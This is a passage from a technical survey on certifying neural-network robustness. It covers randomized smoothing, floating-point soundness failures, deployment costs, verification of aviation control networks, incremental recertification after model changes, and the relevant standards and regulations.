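With Gaussian noise, certified ℓ2 radii have a limit of roughly 5σ, whatever the size of the image. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) argues that ℓ2 radii, too, shrink as $1/\sqrt{d}$, because its upper bound contains this factor. But the bound also contains the typical length of the noise, which grows as $\sqrt{d}$ and cancels it. The main difficulty with ℓ2 is that the noise is much longer than the certified radius, a mismatch that grows with the number of input values, as *Provable Robust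 Classification via Learned Smoothed Densities* (2020) points out.

### Rounding errors

The proofs behind smoothing assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Voráček and Hein (2023), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, show that this can produce badly wrong certificates. Their simplest example classifies a single pixel value $x$ by checking whether

$$(x - a) + a = x, \qquad a = \tfrac{210}{255}.$$

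In exact arithmetic, every $x$ passes this check. On a computer, rounding makes some values of $x$ fail, but almost never those produced by adding noise to $a$. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples, almost all noisy copies of $a$ passed, which gave a certified radius of 1.26 around $a$. But only 46% of noisy copies of 0 passed, so the smoothed classifier gives 0 the other label, even though 0 is only 0.82 from $a$.

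The smoothing theorem relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding leaves traces that can show which input a copy came from, and a classifier can use them to treat the two sets differently. Voráček and Hein extended this method to a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their classifier had 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test images at an ℓ2 radius of 3, although every image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They suggest that a dishonest company could use something similar to pass a regulator's test.

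They also provide a repaired procedure, which runs at essentially the same speed on images and other inputs with a fixed set of possible values. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, the repaired certificates were very similar to the old ones, so published smoothing results are probably about right. Still, there is little reason to keep using the unsound version on images.

Rounding errors can also undermine deterministic verifiers. Voráček and Hein considered this fixable, since a verifier can widen its bounds to allow for rounding. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, reply that such bounds cover the exact mathematical network, while the deployed network's outputs may differ. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, adding $2^{53}$, 1 and $-2^{53}$ in that order gives 0, but adding the 1 last gives 1. The order can depend on the hardware and may vary between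 runs. Szász and colleagues built networks whose behavior depends on such details, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

How much rounding errors matter depends on who supplied the network's weights. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, looked for false certificates from Tobler and colleagues' formally verified certifier, which assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. Murray found none for three normally trained networks, using the test images and standard radii. When an adversary chose the weights to magnify rounding errors, Murray refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. The true shares could be higher, because the search can miss counterexamples.

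Murray also presents a certifier that allows for rounding. It bounds how much rounding could change the network's outputs anywhere in the ball, and requires the predicted class's lead to be large enough to cover that error too. It rejected all the certificates that the search had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. The stricter check lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements before release recovered most of the loss. GPUPoly, which also accounts for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the same networks in 32-bit arithmetic and took more than ten times as long.

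## Running certification in deployed systems

An operator can certify a test set before release, certify every query as it arrives, or certify only some queries. Certifying before release takes the least computation, because the operator does it once for each version of the model. The computation for the other two depends on how many queries arrive and how many forward passes each certificate takes.

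### Passes, hardware and money

A classifier that labels every frame from a camera producing 30 frames a second runs 30 forward passes a second without certificates. Randomised smoothing, at the 2,000 passes per image described earlier, raises this to 60,000. The substitute from Zargarbashi and colleagues takes 51 passes per image, including the label prediction, or 1,530 a second. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs 30, because its certificate comes from the same pass as the prediction.

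Zargarbashi and colleagues also tested a combination that runs full smoothing only on the images the substitute rejects. It averaged 829 passes per image and certified 72% of ImageNet images, compared with 56% for the substitute alone. The combination still provides only the substitute's weaker guarantee, which holds on average rather than for each input. At their setting, this guarantee allows up to 5% of future inputs, on average, to pass the check even though an attacker has changed the prediction.

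Lin and colleagues' ImageNet measurements work out to about 810 passes a second on an A100 GPU. The table uses that speed to convert passes into GPU time and assumes, for illustration, that an A100 rents for $2 an hour. The Lipschitz row is a separate estimate for LipNeXt, which has two billion weights, and assumes that the GPU runs at a tenth of its peak speed.

| Method | Passes per image | A100s for one camera | A100-hours for a million queries | Cost for a million queries |
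|---|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | $0.70 |
| Lipschitz-bounded network | 1 | 1 | 7.5 | $15 |
| Substitute | 51 | 2 | 17.5 | $35 |
| Substitute, then smoothing | 829 | 31 | 284 | $570 |
| Smoothing | 2,000 | 75 | 686 | $1,370 |

A service with a million queries a day would need 29 A100s for smoothing if the queries arrived evenly. If traffic in the busiest hour were three times the average, the service would need about 86. A smaller model or a faster GPU would lower these numbers in proportion.

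Certification must also finish in time for the car to react. If each frame goes to a single GPU, 75 GPUs can keep up with the camera, but each answer arrives about 2.5 seconds after its frame. A car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 69 metres in that time. Splitting the work on each frame across all 75 GPUs could cut the delay to as little as 33 milliseconds. But at up to 400 watts each, the GPUs would draw up to 30 kilowatts, which is more than a typical electric car uses to hold that speed.

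Small onboard computers are too slow even for the substitute, which needs 1,530 passes a second. Lin and colleagues' Jetson Orin Nano made about 1,090 a second on the tiny CIFAR-10 images.

Bound propagation can be fast enough for real-time use on small images. GPUPoly takes a few milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image, which would fit easily between video frames, though the networks it analyzed had low accuracy. Exact search is harder to run under a deadline because its running time is unpredictable.

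None of this is a problem when certification runs before release. Certifying 10,000 images at 2,000 passes each takes about seven A100-hours and costs about $14. At 100,000 passes each, it takes 343 A100-hours and costs about $690.

### Certifying only some queries

One option is to certify queries at random. A service with a million queries a day might certify 1% of them, which would give a good estimate of the certified ratio on live traffic. A sudden fall in that ratio could be an early sign that the inputs have changed. The sample can't be used to measure certified accuracy unless somebody labels it, and certifying it doesn't protect the other 99% of queries.

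With smoothing, those other queries still need about 50 passes each, because the service has to answer them with the smoothed classifier too. Otherwise the audit measures a different model from the one users get. The total is about 70 million passes a day, which takes 24 hours on one A100 and costs $48.

An operator could instead certify only the queries that matter most, such as payments above a certain amount, but an attacker who learns the threshold can stay just below it. Certifying only the low-confidence predictions is also risky, because an attacker can look for a wrong answer that the model gives with high confidence. The combination in the table avoids this problem because every query goes through the substitute first, and its error bound accounts for attacks within the perturbation set.

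### Smoothing an image-matching system

*Double Down on Defense* applies smoothing to perceptual hashes, the short codes that online platforms use to recognise images. Similar images get similar codes, so a platform can check each upload against a list of known harmful or copyrighted images. An attacker tries to change a listed image just enough that its code no longer matches.

The defence, DualShield, repeatedly adds fresh noise to both the upload and the listed image and compares their hash codes. It uses 100 noisy pairs to decide whether the images match and another 5,000 to certify the decision. Each pair contains two images, so one comparison takes 10,200 hash computations if the platform reuses no hashes. The paper reports no running times and leaves reducing the computation to future work.

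Comparing every upload with a long list this way would multiply the work. A platform could compare ordinary codes first and smooth only the near matches, but it would then miss any upload that an attacker had altered enough that its ordinary code was no longer a near match.

DualShield also makes small changes to each listed image before publication, so that later copies match more reliably. This helps only if the attacker starts from the altered version, and a platform can't alter an illegal image that is already circulating.

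The experiments covered eight hashes, with 300 pairs of images for each attack setting. Attackers who knew the whole system succeeded 98.6% of the time against the original hashes. Smoothing lowered this to 43.8%, and adding the changes before publication lowered it to 11.8%. Most of the remaining successes came from the largest attacks, which visibly damaged the image.

The average certified radius was about 0.3, far smaller than the attacks, which had ℓ2 sizes of about 40, 90 and 180. With a noise level of 0.1 and 5,000 samples, no image can get a radius above 0.2993, and seven of the eight hashes average exactly that. The sampling therefore limits the radius, and a better hash would not raise it. On these 512 × 512 images, the certificate covers a change of one brightness level in about 5,800 of the 786,432 values. Changing all of them by one level moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 3.5,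 well outside the certified radius.

One of the eight hashes, C-PDQ, also matched every pair of unrelated images in the test. Its perfect record against attacks is therefore meaningless.

### Control networks verified before use

Aviation researchers have studied a more practical arrangement, in which a developer proves properties of a small control network before anyone uses it.

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. A prototype replaces the system's large lookup tables with 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. Each network takes five numbers, including the distance to the other aircraft and both aircraft's speeds, and scores five possible instructions. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), Katz and colleagues showed that a solver could check exact safety properties of such a network. One property is that the network must not report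 "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

This property covers a range of distances, angles and speeds, rather than a small ball around one recorded encounter. Once a verifier has proved it, it holds for every query in that range, so the aircraft needs only one forward pass per decision and no verifier on board. The range can be specified because the network has only five inputs, each with a physical meaning. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and nobody can write down the region that contains every picture of a stop sign.

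The ACAS Xu proofs apply to prototype networks, so they do not amount to approval of a product. They also cover only the properties that someone listed. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) considers a stricter requirement, that the network agree with the intended policy at every point on a grid of inputs, and reports that formal verification has not yet been applied to it. Running the network at every point may be easier. With 40 values for each of the five inputs, there are about 100 million points, which a GPU could process in seconds for a network this small, though this would not check inputs between the points.

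A vehicle can also drift into danger even when each of its controller's decisions looks reasonable. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) therefore verifies the controller together with equations for how the vehicle moves. Its tool, CLIPPER, starts from a set of possible positions and speeds and bounds every state the vehicle could reach at each time step. It then checks that the vehicle reaches its goal and avoids unsafe states. If the bounds are too loose, it splits either the controller's neurons or the range of possible states.

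CLIPPER was tested on 12 standard problems. Four have specifications that don't hold and so can't be proved. The table covers the other eight.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
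| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7.4 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | unsolved | unsolved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | unsolved | unsolved |

A developer can wait fifteen minutes for a check that runs before release. The two unsolved problems are a bigger concern because they resemble uses where people would want a proof. The proofs also treat time as a series of steps, so they don't directly show what happens between steps.

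The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), a regulator, ran a joint project with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace on formal methods for machine learning. They published the results in 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* discusses where these methods could fit into the design of machine learning systems, with an emphasis on neural networks. According to EASA, the project dealt with the agency's objectives on the stability of learning algorithms and trained models.

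Collins has also contributed a benchmark to the verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe. It contains three convolutional networks that estimate an aircraft part's remaining life from sensor readings taken over time. Airlines could use such estimates to plan maintenance, and pilots could use them in flight. The networks output a number instead of a class, so a certificate must show that the number stays within some range. Collins offers them as a realistic example for future avionics, not as part of a certified product.

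Specialists disagree about how far formal verification can go in aviation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers verifiers too slow for real aerospace models and prefers methods that test a model from the outside. *Bounding the Black Box* argues that the exact problem becomes intractable beyond a few thousand neurons. That limit is too low as a general rule, because GPUPoly proved thousands of images robust on a network with 230,000 neurons, although bound propagation alone isn't complete. *Bounding the Black Box* also raises an objection that is harder to answer, which is that a formal verifier needs the model's architecture and weights, and an outside assessor may not have them.

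### Recertifying a model after a change

A certificate applies to one set of weights. Developers often change a model after training by quantising it (storing the weights with fewer bits), pruning it (removing the least important weights) or training it further. Each change invalidates the earlier certificates, even if the new model gives the same answers on nearly every input.

When the model changes, per-query smoothing needs no extra step, because each new certificate uses the current model. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs a new bound on its Lipschitz constant, since quantising an orthogonal matrix usually leaves it slightly non-orthogonal. Zargarbashi and colleagues' substitute needs its error bound worked out again for the new model. A developer who certifies a test set must recertify the whole set, which can take hours or days.

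Ugare, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification*, reuse the earlier samples. Suppose the original model returns class A on at least a share $\underline{p}$ of noisy copies, and that the two models disagree on at most a share $\zeta$ of them. The new model must then return A on at least $\underline{p} - \zeta$ of the copies, so its certified radius is at least

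$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p} - \zeta).$$

This saves time because estimating a share close to zero takes fewer samples than estimating one near 50%. For the same precision, Ugare and colleagues give 41,500 samples for a true share of 5% and 216,900 for a true share of 50%.

For example, suppose σ is 1 and the original model's lower bound is 80%. The developer runs the new model on 1,000 of the original noisy copies and finds three disagreements. With 99.9% confidence, the models disagree on at most 1.3% of all copies, so the new bound is 78.7% and the radius is 0.80. If the developer instead started again with 1,000 noisy copies and the new model classified 800 of them as A, the bound would be about 76% and the radius 0.71.

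The program stores the original predictions and the random seeds that produced the noise, so it never has to rerun the old model. The stored data take up less than 2 megabytes. When the original bound is already close to 100%, the program samples the new model in the usual way, because comparing it with the old one would gain little.

For a 110-layer CIFAR-10 network quantised to 8 bits, this method cut the time to certify 500 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71, with the same average radius. On ImageNet the proportional saving was much smaller, from 53.9 hours to 40.6. These times are long partly because the 8-bit models ran on a CPU. The method works better with more noise, where the votes are less one-sided, and worse when the model changes more. For an ImageNet network with 20% of its weights pruned, the method was slower than certifying from scratch at two of the three noise levels, taking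 about 15% longer. None of these times include certifying the original model.

IVAN, which Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, introduced, does something similar for branch and bound. It saves the tree of splits from the original proof and uses it on the new network as follows:

1. Remove the splits that did little to improve the bounds.
2. Compute new bounds for the subproblems at the ends of the remaining branches.
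3. Split any subproblem that still fails, giving preference to the ReLUs that were most useful last time.

In a small example, the original proof took nine bound computations, and a new proof for the updated network would also take nine. Starting from its five final subproblems reduces this to five, and removing unhelpful splits reduces it to three. The result is still sound because IVAN computes every bound on the new network and uses the old proof only to decide where to split.

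Ugare and colleagues report an average speedup of 2.4 times on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks and 3.8 times on ACAS Xu. Hard problems gained most, with one falling from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, while easy ones sometimes became slightly slower. The old tree was usually more useful after quantising to 16 bits than to 8, as expected from a smaller change. The largest network had only 9,508 neurons and the baselines ran on CPUs, so the gain over a modern GPU verifier could differ.

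The saved tree refers to particular ReLUs, so the new network must have the same architecture. *MUC-G4* (2025) extends the idea to pruning that removes whole neurons. It records small sets of constraints that cannot all hold at once in the original network and uses them to guide the search in the compressed one.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) addresses repeated verification of an unchanged network. If a combination of ReLU signs is impossible within a radius of 0.1, it is also impossible within 0.05, so a verifier searching for the certified radius can skip that combination when it checks the smaller radius. This made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

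All these methods help with a fixed test set or list of properties, but they help little with live queries, because a new input has no earlier samples or search tree to reuse.

### What standards and laws ask for

The 2023 international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 sets out how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks. Like other ISO standards, it is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

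Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is legally binding, requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It does not require a formal certificate or set a radius, so a provider could rely on adversarial training, attack tests and monitoring. The duty to perform consistently gives providers a reason to repeat their tests after an update.

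According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, EASA asks in its guidance for evidence that a model is stable and robust across all the conditions it is designed for, including rare ones. It also asks for limits on how much worse the model could perform on new data than on test data. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence, but EASA does not prescribe particular tools.

### Compute, accuracy, effort and demand

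None of the projects described above is a live service that issues a certificate with every answer. The computation required is part of the reason, but it matters much less when there are few queries. A hospital that classified 1,000 scans a day with smoothing would need two million passes, which would take about 41 minutes on an A100 and cost about $1.40 a day at $2 an hour.

The hospital would probably worry more about accuracy. If its model did as badly as Zargarbashi and colleagues' smoothed ImageNet model, doctors would have to review about 300 scans a day and would still miss errors among the certified ones.

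Huang and colleagues' smoothed spam filter was only 0.2 points less accurate than the ordinary one, but it took 3.3 seconds per message. Filtering a million messages a day would take 917 A100-hours and cost about $1,830 each day, which is a lot for filtering email.

Engineering effort is harder to quantify. Smoothing usually requires retraining the model and building a fallback, and a Lipschitz-bounded network requires replacing the existing model. A company does much of this work only once, so it should deter small companies more than large ones.

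Ugare and colleagues say that developers still rely mainly on test accuracy because a model must be verified again after every change. If they are right, faster recertification would help. But demand may be weak simply because the law doesn't require certificates and most certificates don't cover the stickers, rotations or reworded prompts that an operator is likely to face. A hospital that could easily afford the GPU time might still see little reason to use it for certification.
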